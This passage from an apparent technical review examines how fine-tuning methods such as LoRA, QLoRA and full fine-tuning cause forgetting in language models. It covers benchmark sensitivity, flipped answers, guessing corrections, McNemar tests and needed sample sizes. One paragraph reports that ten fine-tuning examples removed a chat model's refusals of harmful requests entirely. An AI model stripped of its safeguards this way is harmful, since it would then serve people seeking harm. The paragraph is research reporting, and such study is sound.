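| Share of the expected information in the reply | −0.9% | −14.1% | −18.5% |
| Length of replies | −3.4% | −35.8% | −39.3% |
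| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −6.9% | −41.3% | −46.5% |

Llama models also lost up to 29.4% on the multilingual tests, while Gemma models hardly changed. Consistency across several turns of conversation fell by 16.6% for Llama and 10.2% for Gemma. Every family showed only minor losses in using supplied text, staying faithful to evidence, and handling long inputs. Larger models weren't consistently more stable than smaller ones.

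DPO did much less damage than supervised training. With the same data, learning rate and batch size, supervised training lowered the average measure by 12.7%, while DPO lowered it by 2.7%. Replacing the legal data with general instruction data reduced some losses and increased others.

The measures also tended to vary independently. Across all the models and training runs, two-thirds of the pairs of measures had a correlation weaker than 0.3, and the median was 0.21. This is the paper's best argument for using a wide range of measures, because a good result on one is weak evidence of good results on the others.

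#### What CapTrack shows about LoRA

There is much less evidence on PEFT. Thede and colleagues trained the medium-sized models on the legal data with LoRA at several ranks. Higher ranks improved legal performance but increased forgetting. On Llama-3.1-8B, they also varied the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.00001 at ranks 8, 16 and 32, and higher rates had the same two effects at every rank. They conclude that LoRA reduces forgetting only by making the model learn less.

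Both sweeps report a single average over all capabilities. They don't show whether LoRA would have protected the 80B model's other languages, or whether LoRA and full fine-tuning weaken the same capabilities. The learning rates were also low, at most a twentieth of the one in Huang and colleagues' supervised PEFT runs.

#### When drift is not damage

Thede and colleagues caution that drift is not always harmful. Shorter, plainer replies may suit someone who wants a legal summary but disappoint someone who wants a conversation. In many of their runs, a model's default behaviour changed considerably while its scores under CAN stayed stable, so the model had kept its capabilities.

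One of the largest drifts in the study may be an improvement. To test how models handle incomplete requests, Thede and colleagues took long prompts that end with a question and cut off the last 100 tokens, which removed the question. The score is how often the model attempts a response instead of refusing. After supervised training on the legal data, it fell by 54.9% for Gemma and 17.5% for Llama. Ideally, the model would point out that the question is missing, but refusing is arguably better than inventing a question to answer. Adding this drop to a drop in mathematics scores would therefore give a total with no clear meaning.

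### Which benchmarks react least

A benchmark can also be poor at detecting losses in the ability it covers. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) ran seven standard benchmarks on four instruction-tuned models before and after training them on new documents. One set of documents was 5,000 invented news articles that contradict what the models had learned. The runs included full fine-tuning and LoRA at rank 16.

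The table shows, in percentage points, how much each score had gained from post-training (all the training between the pretrained model and the released assistant) and how much it then changed after training on the news articles. Besides benchmarks described earlier, the table includes GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MuSR (reasoning about short stories) and a set of difficult competition mathematics problems.

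| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B: post-training | Qwen: full | Qwen: LoRA | Llama-3.1-8B: post-training | Llama: full | Llama: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | +4.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | +4.6 | −1.6 | +0.2 |
| GPQA | +1.2 | −1.9 | −1.2 | −1.8 | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | +0.8 | −4.6 | −3.0 | +5.3 | −3.1 | −0.4 |
| MuSR | +1.7 | +0.9 | +3.1 | +1.6 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| IFEval | +23.5 | −14.9 | −4.8 | +69.7 | −17.1 | −4.4 |
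| Mathematics | +22.4 | −25.4 | −6.3 | +15.9 | −6.2 | −1.7 |
| HumanEval | +22.6 | −9.2 | 0.0 | +26.8 | −8.5 | −3.1 |

Across all four models, full fine-tuning on the news articles lowered IFEval by 8 to 17 points, while BBH and GPQA never fell by more than 2. A developer who checked only BBH and GPQA would have found almost nothing wrong with a Qwen model that had lost half its mathematics score. MMLU-Pro was less steady than the other knowledge and reasoning tests, falling 7.8 points for Qwen3-8B.

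Padmanabhan and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning pushes a model back toward its pretrained state, so it mainly loses what post-training added. For each model, they calculated the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later loss under full fine-tuning. The correlation was 0.83 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.94 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.56 for Qwen3-8B. The same calculation on the LoRA figures in the table gives about 0.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.9 for Llama, so the pattern seems to carry over to LoRA, though the losses are smaller.

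Each of these correlations rests on only seven benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correlation mostly reflects a gap between two clusters of benchmarks. Post-training had raised scores on IFEval, mathematics and HumanEval by nearly the same amount, yet the model lost 15, 25 and 9 points on them, respectively. The size of the earlier gain therefore doesn't predict the size of the loss among benchmarks within the vulnerable group.

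The answer format could also explain the pattern. The three benchmarks whose scores fell most require the model to write an answer, such as a working function, that a program then checks. The others are mostly multiple choice. In this set of tests, the ones that rely on skills from post-training are also the ones that require a full written answer, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

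The Qwen3-8B results are mixed evidence for the reversion idea. The pretrained version scored higher on BBH than the released model (56.5% against 47.4%), and full fine-tuning on the news articles raised the released model's score to 53.9%. News articles are unlikely to have taught it to solve reasoning puzzles, so a return toward the pretrained version is a reasonable explanation. But the pretrained version also scored higher on MMLU-Pro (47.4% against 34.7%), and there the same training lowered the released model's score to 26.9% instead of raising it.

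GPQA questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 25% and 30%, with Qwen3-8B at 25.3%, so their scores had almost no room to fall. A steady GPQA score is therefore no evidence that these models retained their capabilities.

The LoRA results also bear on the earlier question of whether LoRA protects a model better than a smaller full update would. Padmanabhan and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method in the table, the one that taught the news best. They then looked for lower rates that limited full fine-tuning's losses on IFEval, mathematics and HumanEval to about five points each. At such a rate, the fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.3% of the news questions correctly and scored 76.7% on IFEval, compared with 35.6% and 75.9% for LoRA at the shared rate. Full fine-tuning also did slightly better than LoRA on Llama.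 The researchers did not search for a better LoRA rate, so LoRA might have improved too.

The paper's own method did better than either of the other two on the news questions. It trains the model to predict a sentence as the original model would when given the preceding text, so the model learns new facts without being rewarded for other changes. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way answered 44.2% of the news questions correctly and lost 3.0 points on IFEval.

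#### Tests too close to the training data

Benchmarks can also lose sensitivity at the top of their range. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) used LoRA to train fourteen pretrained models to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. The training data covered 160 experiments and 10.7 million choices. The score is the average negative log-probability of the choices people made, so lower is better.

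The eight main models scored almost the same, between 0.509 and 0.537, on new participants in experiments from the training data. On eighteen experiments that were not in the training data, their scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread almost nine times as wide. All fourteen trained models beat the best untrained one on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones.

These scores measure performance on the target task and how far it transfers, so they are not evidence of forgetting. They do show how much a test can miss when it resembles the training data. A developer who tested only on held-out fine-tuning examples would have the same problem.

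### A score far below guessing

Some scores fall too far to be explained by a loss of knowledge. After their main comparison of PEFT methods, Huang and colleagues also ran six general benchmarks on many of the same models. The table shows the scores, in percent, for Llama-3.2-3B after mathematics training. Three of the trained rows are for PEFT methods with supervised training, one is for full fine-tuning, and one is for LoRA with reinforcement learning.

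| Training | WinoGrande | ARC | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 25 | 25 | 25 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, LoRA rank 8 | 55.7 | 77.6 | 64.2 | 62.3 | 77.7 | 59.8 |
| Supervised, VeRA | 57.5 | 71.9 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 77.5 | 56.1 |
| Supervised, LoRA rank 8 | 12.2 | 39.7 | 63.5 | 58.4 | 73.5 | 48.8 |
| Supervised, full fine-tuning | 12.7 | 41.7 | 63.8 | 59.8 | 71.8 | 54.9 |
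| Supervised, PiSSA rank 8 | 4.9 | 12.5 | 24.8 | 25.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

As on Social IQa, the LoRA model did much worse than guessing on WinoGrande, scoring 12.2% on two-option questions. If it had given a valid answer every time, it would have chosen the wrong option on about 88% of the questions. It could be wrong that often only if it could tell the right option from the wrong one.

The likelier explanation is that the scoring program couldn't find a valid answer in most of the replies. The score is the share of replies with a valid answer multiplied by the accuracy among them. If the model was as accurate as its counterpart from reinforcement learning, the share of usable replies was

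12.2% / 55.7% ≈ 22%

Even if the model was only guessing, the share would be about 24%. Either way, roughly three-quarters of the replies received no credit, regardless of the model's knowledge.

This remains an inference. Huang and colleagues give no scores for the starting model on these six tests, so the comparison has to use the model trained with reinforcement learning instead. That is a fair substitute, since it scored 52.2% on the three original general tests and the starting model scored 53.0%. They say only that the scoring followed the evaluation software OpenCompass, with one reply per question, and don't explain how the software extracts an answer. The model must have written out its replies, because comparing the probabilities of two options always yields a valid choice. It may have used an unexpected format or reached the length limit discussed earlier.

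Full fine-tuning on the same data gave nearly the same WinoGrande score, so the problem isn't specific to LoRA. It also doesn't affect every benchmark. The LoRA model scored within one point of its reinforcement-learning counterpart on HellaSwag and within four points on MMLU, so it could still answer some multiple-choice questions in an acceptable format.

False alarms on one or two tests can account for most of a gap in average scores. Over all six benchmarks, the LoRA model trained with supervised fine-tuning averaged 49.4% and the one trained with reinforcement learning averaged 66.2%. WinoGrande and ARC account for about four-fifths of that gap. Without them, the averages are 61.1% and 66.0%, which still suggests a loss, but a much smaller one.

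PiSSA's results look more like real damage. The model scored almost exactly at chance on MMLU and HellaSwag, solved 2% of the word problems, and wrote no working programs. Formatting errors could have lowered any one of these scores, but they are less likely to explain failure on all of the tests, which require very different kinds of answers.

To guard against this kind of false alarm, CapTrack uses a language model to check multiple-choice replies that don't fit the expected format against the reference answer. Its combined WinoGrande and HellaSwag measure fell by only 6.3% for Llama models and 1.9% for Gemma models after supervised training on legal data. The training was different and much gentler, so the contrast is only suggestive.

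Some scores in the additional results are barely informative about capability. Qwen2.5-7B scored between 29% and 38% on ARC after nearly every kind of mathematics training, including reinforcement learning, although the smaller Llama model could reach 78%. PiSSA had the best ARC score among these Qwen models, 45.4%, even though it was the most damaged and had fallen to 0.6% on HumanEval and 16.3% on GSM8K. These ARC scores therefore probably reflect how often the scoring software finds an answer in the model's output.

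For the same reason, a benchmark's sensitivity varies from case to case, so a developer can't look up a fixed value for it. The table gives cases in which one model's score barely changed and another's fell sharply on the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | Small change | Large fall |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Qwen3-Next-80B, full fine-tuning on legal data: +0.7% (relative) | Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning on news: 85.3% to 68.1% |
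| BBH | Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA on mathematics: 69.2% to 66.4% | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA on mathematics: 49.8% to 20.0% |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA on mathematics: 58.4%, compared with 62.3% after reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA on mathematics: 29.2%, compared with 61.9% after reinforcement learning |

In the BBH and MMLU rows, both models trained on the same mathematics problems with the same method. The BBH scores suggest that Llama lost a lot of capability and Qwen hardly any, but the MMLU scores suggest the reverse. The size of Llama's BBH drop is also uncertain, because Huang and colleagues list two scores for the model before this training, 49.8% and 59.3%.

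Most of Qwen's fall to 29.2% on MMLU is more likely a second false alarm than a real loss of knowledge, though the model may well have lost some. Guessing would give 25%, so a real fall to 29.2% would mean that the model had lost nearly all of its general knowledge. But it still solved 75.6% of the HumanEval problems, compared with 76.8% for the model trained with reinforcement learning, and the two models scored the same on WinoGrande.

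## What can an unchanged average conceal?

A benchmark's average can stay the same while individual answers change, because newly wrong answers can offset newly correct ones. To see these changes, an evaluator has to compare the answers from before and after training question by question.

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, sort the questions into four groups:

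| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | Kept | Lost |
| Wrong before | Gained | Never right |

With *N* questions in total, they define

*F* = lost / *N* and *G* = gained / *N*

The paper uses *F* to measure forgetting and calls *G* backward transfer. Accuracy changes by *G* − *F*, so the score barely moves when both are large but nearly equal.

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, then loses 80 of those answers and gains 75 others. The share of all questions lost (*F*) is 8.0%, the share gained (*G*) is 7.5%, and the score falls by half a percentage point. But the model has lost 11.4% of its 700 initially correct answers. Some papers divide losses by all the questions and others by only the initially correct ones, which gives a larger percentage for the same losses.

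Harmon and colleagues count this way because knowing one US president doesn't make up for forgetting another. The argument is weaker for interchangeable exercises, because a model that starts getting one addition problem right and another wrong may still be just as good at adding.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

On a multiple-choice test, a correct answer that a model loses after fine-tuning may only have been a lucky guess. To estimate how often models guess correctly, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the *k* options with equal probability. On average, there is then one lucky guess for every *k* − 1 wrong ones, so a model with accuracy *a* gets (1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) of all questions right by luck.

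They multiply the lucky share before training by the error rate after it:

*F*chance = (1 − *a*before)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*after)

Corrected forgetting is *F* minus this term, or zero if the result would be negative. The chance term for gains is the same, so the correction normally reduces losses and gains by the same amount and leaves their difference unchanged.

If accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, the share of questions answered correctly by luck before training is 20%/3, or about 6.7%. Multiplying that by the 30% error rate after training gives a chance term of 2 points. Raw forgetting is at least 10 points, and more if the model also answered some questions correctly that it had missed before, so subtracting the chance term leaves at least 8 points. The published paper and its first version, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), both give the result as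 "about 6%", which does not follow from their formula.

The formula can also remove too little. If an unchanged model knows 73.3% of the answers and guesses afresh at the other 26.7% on every run, it scores 80% each time. Between two runs it loses 26.7% × ¼ × ¾ = 5% of the answers and gains another 5%, all by chance, but the formula removes only 6.7% × 20% = 1.3 points. The formula uses the overall error rate of 20%, but the model will probably guess again at a question it guessed at before, with a 75% chance of error.

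However, real models don't guess evenly among the answer options. A model that always picks the same letter when unsure would produce no chance flips, so the formula would remove too much. The corrected figures are best read as rough estimates.

### How much common training pipelines lose

Harmon and colleagues compared about 30 released models with the models their developers started from, using 18 public datasets and at least three runs per dataset. They don't identify any of these models as adapter-trained, so the results are at most indirect evidence about PEFT.

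They call corrected forgetting low when it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that. It was low in 22 of the 31 comparisons in their tables that don't involve merged models. They conclude that widely used pipelines cause far less forgetting than research on continual learning would suggest. Models trained on small reasoning datasets lost little, and larger models generally lost less than smaller ones. The table shows corrected totals for seven of the models, as percentages of all questions.

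| Model | Training | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2, 32B | Reinforcement learning | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| LIMO v2, 32B | Small reasoning dataset | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Large reasoning dataset | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| Nemotron code reasoning, 7B | Large code dataset | 17.7 | 6.7 |
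| OpenMath2, 8B | Large mathematics dataset | 28.8 | 4.2 |

INTELLECT-2 and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct both had almost the same accuracy as their starting models. But INTELLECT-2 changed few answers, while the coding model changed more than one in six, even after the correction.

Some of the coding model's flips may come from how the models were tested. Its starting model was only pretrained, so Harmon and colleagues gave that model worked examples in the prompt, whereas the instruction-tuned version got only instructions. The scoring software also missed right answers that some code-trained models put inside a program. When a second language model extracted the answers, the most extreme results shrank but the overall trends stayed the same. Harmon and colleagues also caution that a model may still have the knowledge behind an answer it no longer gets right.

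An overall score can also hide differences between subjects. Instruction tuning slightly raised Qwen2.5-14B's overall score, but in the group of tests labelled Knowledge, the model lost 23.4% and gained only 5.1%. Gains elsewhere, including 21.6% on written mathematics problems, made up for this.

### Two cases in which gains offset losses

In *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions and tested it on 512 questions from each of four unrelated tasks: school science, pronoun puzzles, everyday physics and arithmetic word problems. The settings match those of the paper's full fine-tuning experiments, so these runs probably trained all the weights. Averaged over two training runs, 3.56% of the answers (about 73 of 2,048) went from right to wrong and 3.61% (about 74) went from wrong to right. The losses and gains almost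 cancelled, leaving a net change of +0.05 percentage points.

Cho and colleagues also found that the gap between the two measures widened with the learning rate. They trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to classify the stance of Chinese texts, probably again with full fine-tuning. At a learning rate of 0.0000001, average accuracy on the four unrelated tasks fell by 0.1 points, and the model kept 97.0% of its initially correct answers. At ten times that rate, average accuracy fell by 2.0 points, but the model kept 89.6% of those answers, and accuracy on one of the four tasks fell by 9.6 points.

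In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 1,555 MMLU questions, of which it answered 877 correctly. They then trained it on the 678 it got wrong, using rank-16 LoRA on the attention matrices only. The model learned 168 of these but forgot 176 (20.1%) of the questions it had first answered correctly, so its score on the whole set fell by only half a percentage point. Full fine-tuning that also taught the model 168 questions made it forget 188.

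This average mixes gains on the target task with losses of earlier abilities, because the model had trained on the questions it newly answered correctly. A developer who looked only at the combined score would see neither the gains nor the losses.

Guessing can change which answers are right even if the model's knowledge stays the same. If a model made a new random guess each time at every question it didn't know, the expected numbers of answers lost and gained would each equal the number of initially wrong answers divided by the number of options. The last column below gives this figure for the LoRA runs, assuming four options as in the paper's sample prompts.

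| Test | Right before | Lost | Gained | Change in score | Expected losses from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 877 of 1,555 | 176 | 168 | −0.5 | 170 |
| ARC-Challenge | 946 of 1,270 | 79 | 104 | +2.0 | 81 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 568 of 1,272 | 286 | 193 | −7.3 | 176 |

On MMLU, both the losses and the gains are close to what guessing alone would produce, so the 20% figure is weak evidence that the model lost any factual knowledge. Yang and colleagues set the model to always pick its most probable answer, which rules out random variation between runs. But training could still have changed which answers it picked when it lacked the relevant knowledge, for example by making it less likely to choose a particular letter. The MedQA losses are far too large to explain this way. On a fourth test, CommonsenseQA, the model lost 164 correct answers and gained 86, and guessing would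 account for fewer than 70 of the losses.

Yang and colleagues use these counts to test a remedy. They compute each weight's gradient (the rate at which the model's error changes as the weight changes) on the old questions and on the new ones. If the two gradients have opposite signs, any small change to the weight that reduces error on the new questions increases it on the old ones. Their method freezes those weights, about half of the model, and trains the rest, so it isn't parameter-efficient in the usual sense.

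With this method, the model learned 168 MMLU questions and forgot none. But the method had used all 877 initially correct questions to decide which weights to freeze, so this result shows only that it protected those questions. When half of the old questions were withheld from that step, the model forgot 10.9% of the withheld ones, compared with 26.0% under full fine-tuning. In a separate test with reworded prompts, it forgot 98 questions, compared with 263 under full fine-tuning. The method clearly reduced forgetting in both tests but did not eliminate it.

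### Flips that come from decoding

Sampled answers can vary between runs even when the weights stay the same. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *q*, the chance of a right answer followed by a wrong one is *q*(1 − *q*), or one in four when *q* = 0.5. An unchanged model with *q* = 0.5 on a tenth of the questions, and fixed answers to the rest, would on average appear to lose the ability to answer 2.5% of the questions and gain the ability to answer another 2.5%.

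Running the starting model twice measures this noise. The evaluator uses the same prompts and sampling settings, changes only the random seed, and counts the flips between the two runs. None of these flips can come from training, because the weights are identical. If 2.5% of answers change from right to wrong between the two runs, and 6% do between the starting model and the fine-tuned model, training accounts for roughly 3.5 percentage points. The subtraction is approximate because fine-tuning can also make a model's answers more or less variable.

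Always choosing the most probable token removes sampling noise. Small rounding differences between runs can still flip an answer when two tokens are nearly tied, so a rerun is useful with this method too.

Measuring the spread between seeds does not replace this check. Harmon and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which leaves some randomness, and the standard deviation of total forgetting was usually below one point. That shows only that the number of flips is stable, since every run could contain about the same number of noise flips on different questions.

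Their stricter measure counts a question as lost only if the starting model gets it right in two runs and the trained model gets it wrong in two. If the chance of a correct answer stays at *q* = 0.5, the question is now wrongly counted as lost one time in sixteen instead of one in four. This measure and the guessing correction ranked the sub-benchmarks similarly, which suggests that the main patterns are not noise but doesn't confirm the size of the losses.

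Harmon and colleagues suspect that training left INTELLECT-2 largely unchanged, yet after the correction, 1.3% of its answers still went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right. These figures give a rough idea of how many answers flip when a model has barely changed. If a smaller model is unsure more often, more of its answers would probably flip.

### Testing whether a net change is real

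Even with no decoding noise, a benchmark is only a sample of the questions one could ask. A model that answers 70% of all such questions correctly will score a little above or below 70% on any particular 1,000, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000), or 1.4 points. If two models each answered a different set of 1,000 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 2 points and a 95% interval of 4 points in each direction.

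Testing both models on the same questions removes much of this uncertainty, since a hard question is usually hard for both. Only flips contribute to the difference in scores, so with a flip rate of 7.2%, as in the Qwen3-4B run, the standard error on 1,000 questions falls to √(0.072/1,000), or about 0.85 points.

McNemar's test uses this pairing. It starts from the assumption that training has no net effect, in which case each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like the toss of a fair coin. The *p*-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), which applies the test to QLoRA models, gives the exact formula. For *n* flips, of which *m* go in the less common direction,

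*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)] / 2ⁿ

with a maximum of 1. C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. An example in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has 20 paired questions, of which one method gains eight and loses one relative to the other. The formula gives *p* = 2 × (1 + 9)/512 = 0.039. The 11 questions on which the methods agree play no part.

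How evenly the flips split between the two methods matters more than how many there are. *TALAN* (2026) compares a new fine-tuning method with LoRA on GPQA. With one starting model, only the new method was right on 26 questions and only LoRA was right on 12, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.03. With another starting model, the split was 17 to 15, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.86.

McNemar's test would find no significant change in the Qwen3-4B run, where 74 gains offset 73 losses. The test detects a net change, so a high *p*-value is no evidence that the model kept its old answers. Checking that requires counting the lost answers and comparing the count with that from a rerun of the starting model.

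#### How many questions it takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting a net loss of size δ at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (flip rate) / δ²

paired questions. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection, known as the power. For a one-point loss with 7.2% of answers flipping, this gives 7.85 × 0.072/0.0001, or about 5,600 questions. Without pairing, a fall from 70% to 69% would take about 33,000 questions for each model.

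| Net loss | Paired, 7.2% flip | Paired, 22% flip | Unpaired, from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5,600 | 17,300 | 33,000 |
| 2 points | 1,400 | 4,300 | 8,400 |
| 3 points | 630 | 1,900 | 3,800 |
| 5 points | 220 | 690 | 1,400 |

The 22% column matches the flip rate in the LoRA run on MMLU. Decoding noise adds flips in both directions, so it raises the number of questions needed even though it doesn't systematically raise or lower the score. Averaging several runs of each model reduces the number of extra questions.

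### Did QLoRA prevent forgetting in the FORM study?

In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write FORM, a language that particle physicists use to manipulate very large algebraic expressions. The training used QLoRA at rank 16 and 4-bit precision on 4,633 examples. On 664 tasks with known outputs, the model's score rose from 0% to 97.7%.

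Chargeishvili then ran three general benchmarks and concluded that QLoRA "effectively prevents catastrophic forgetting".

| Benchmark | Questions | Before | After | Net answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9,183 | 76.5% | 73.9% | about 239 |
| GSM8K | 200 | 92.0% | 90.5% | 3 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 63.4% | 62.8% | 1 |

The GSM8K and HumanEval changes are too small to be statistically significant, whichever answers flipped. For GSM8K, a net loss of three gives a *p*-value of 0.25 if the model loses three answers and gains none, and any additional flips raise it. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026), which studies chains of language models, reports a net difference of three on GPQA, with 12 flips one way and 9 the other (*p* = 0.66). The 0.25 minimum also applies to the French grammar test described earlier, where full fine-tuning led to a net loss of three sentence pairs out of 1,761. For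 HumanEval, a net loss of one always gives *p* = 1.

These results don't show that the model kept its abilities either. If 7.2% of the answers flipped, the 95% interval for the GSM8K change runs from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of 2, and the HumanEval interval is similar. A higher flip rate would widen both.

MMLU is larger, so sampling error is a very unlikely explanation for its 2.6-point fall. Even ignoring the pairing, the standard error is about 0.64 points, and the 95% interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to 3.9. The model lost at least 239 of roughly 7,025 initially correct answers, or 3.4%, and more if it also corrected some initially wrong ones. The paper doesn't give the paired counts needed to calculate the exact number, although it uses McNemar's exact test to compare models on the FORM tasks.

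The only benchmark large enough to detect a small loss did detect one. The loss is modest for such a large gain on the target task, and "limited forgetting" would describe it well. We can't tell whether QLoRA kept the loss small, because the three retention scores include no fully fine-tuned model for comparison.

### Supporting a claim of no change

Researchers often treat a non-significant difference as evidence of stability. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes accuracy as stable after LoRA training because a fall from 84.2% to 82.3% on 158 questions was not significant. The paper's test treats the two scores as independent. Under that assumption, the 95% interval runs from a loss of about 10 percentage points to a gain of about 6, so the result is compatible with both stability and serious damage.

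A researcher can test a claim of equivalence directly by deciding in advance how large a difference would matter, then checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within that margin. Alderete and colleagues ran this equivalence test on target-task accuracy, with a margin of 2 points and 15 training runs per method. After they tuned the learning rates, LoRA scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%. The interval ran from zero to 0.75 points in LoRA's favour, so they could call the two methods equivalent.

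The same approach can be used to confirm retention. If the true change is zero and 7.2% of answers flip, about 1,500 paired questions give an 80% chance of confirming that the change is within 2 points. None of the three FORM benchmarks would pass with that margin, because the MMLU loss is too large and the other two tests have too few questions.

Testing a single fine-tuned model provides evidence about only that model, however many questions the test has. In Alderete and colleagues' experiments, LoRA's target score varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1.99 points at the original learning rate and 0.65 at the tuned one. Retention may also vary between runs, so a claim that a method such as QLoRA prevents forgetting needs evidence from several training runs and enough questions.

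## Is a capability that vanishes from the scores erased or only inaccessible?

Comparing a model's answers to each question before and after fine-tuning shows which correct answers it lost. But the comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning destroyed the information behind a lost answer or only made that information hard to reach. Psychologists have the same problem when a person can't remember something.

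Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if a person still stores it, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They tested 929 high-school students on lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. Each word, or small group of words, followed the name of its category, such as "weapons" before "bomb, cannon". Half of the students then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half wrote them on sheets that listed the category names. When the list had 48 words from 48 categories, students recalled about 16 words without the category names and about 35 with them.

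Both groups had heard the same list and did not know how they would be tested, so they must have stored about the same number of words. The students with blank lines therefore had many more words in memory than they could produce. Guessing from the category names explains very little of the difference between the groups. For the list with the smallest reliable difference, Tulving and Pearlstone estimated that guessing added 0.16 words, while the actual difference was 1.7. Some words may still have been erased, since even the students with category names missed about 13 of the 48.

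### Evidence in a network

The experiment works because the two groups differ only at the time of the test. Researchers can make the same kind of comparison exactly with a network by copying its weights and changing one thing about the copy. If the change restores the right answers without supplying them, the network still had the capability. Many tests may violate this condition because they train the model further or train a new classifier on its activations, and both can add information.

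Erasure is harder to establish, because a failed attempt to recover the capability shows only that one method didn't work. We could prove that the two-by-two network in the first section had lost the information, because both inputs gave identical outputs. Nobody can check a large model this way for every input, so a claim of erasure has to be based on many different attempts that all failed.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, tried to remove capabilities from Llama-2-7B. For each of 21 two-option tasks, they used full fine-tuning to teach the model the task, then trained it on the same questions with randomly chosen answers. Accuracy on new questions fell toward 50% for some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the model kept answering well on others, such as science questions.

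Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's activations and predicts whether an offered answer is correct. The random-label training hardly changed the probe's accuracy, even on tasks where the model's own answers were now no better than chance. The activations still contained information about which answers were correct. But the probe was trained on correct labels, so its accuracy does not show that the model could use that information.

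### Relearning from other facts

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, used a test that produces actual answers. They trained a model from random weights on invented biographies, so they knew exactly which facts it had learned. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer. The training had three stages, and both fine-tuning stages updated all the weights:

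1. Pretraining on biographies of 100,000 people.
2. Fine-tuning on questions and answers about people from that group (the old task).
3. Fine-tuning on the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people (the new task).

Accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the third stage, which lasted 62,500 steps.

To test whether the model still stored the old facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies of it from different points in training. They trained each copy for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so this extra training could teach the model how to answer the test questions but not the answers themselves. A model that no longer stored the facts would have had to guess, for example by picking one of 100 college majors.

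After extra training, copies of the model from the first 150 steps answered nearly all of the held-out questions correctly. Copies from the end of the third stage answered 96% correctly, while the final model without the extra training answered only 11%. Zheng and colleagues call this spurious forgetting, a fall in performance that training on unrelated facts can reverse.

They report a similar reversal in a released model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, where they probably again trained all the weights. Fine-tuning on ten examples that redefined the assistant's identity cut its rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and fine-tuning on ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of stored knowledge, because refusing is a single behaviour that ten examples might teach from scratch.

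#### Why freezing the lower layers helped

Zheng and colleagues found that the first 150 steps of training on the new task changed the weights in much the same directions as training on the old task had, which suggests that these steps were undoing the old task's changes. Later steps changed the lower layers in directions nearly perpendicular to those.

A change in a low layer passes through every layer above it. In a simplified network of *L* linear layers, Zheng and colleagues show that the final output shifts by at most

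*L*ε(1 + δ)^(*L*−1) × (size of the input)

where ε limits the change to each layer and δ limits the size of its original weights. Freezing the lower layers removes their contribution. A lower upper limit doesn't guarantee a smaller shift, so the experiment is better evidence than the formula.

Freezing the bottom seven layers and the input embeddings, and stopping once new-task accuracy passed 99%, raised old-task accuracy from 11% to 44% while training less than half of the parameters. Mixing in 20% of the old questions worked much better, at 77%. Freezing more layers slowed learning and led to more forgetting late in training.

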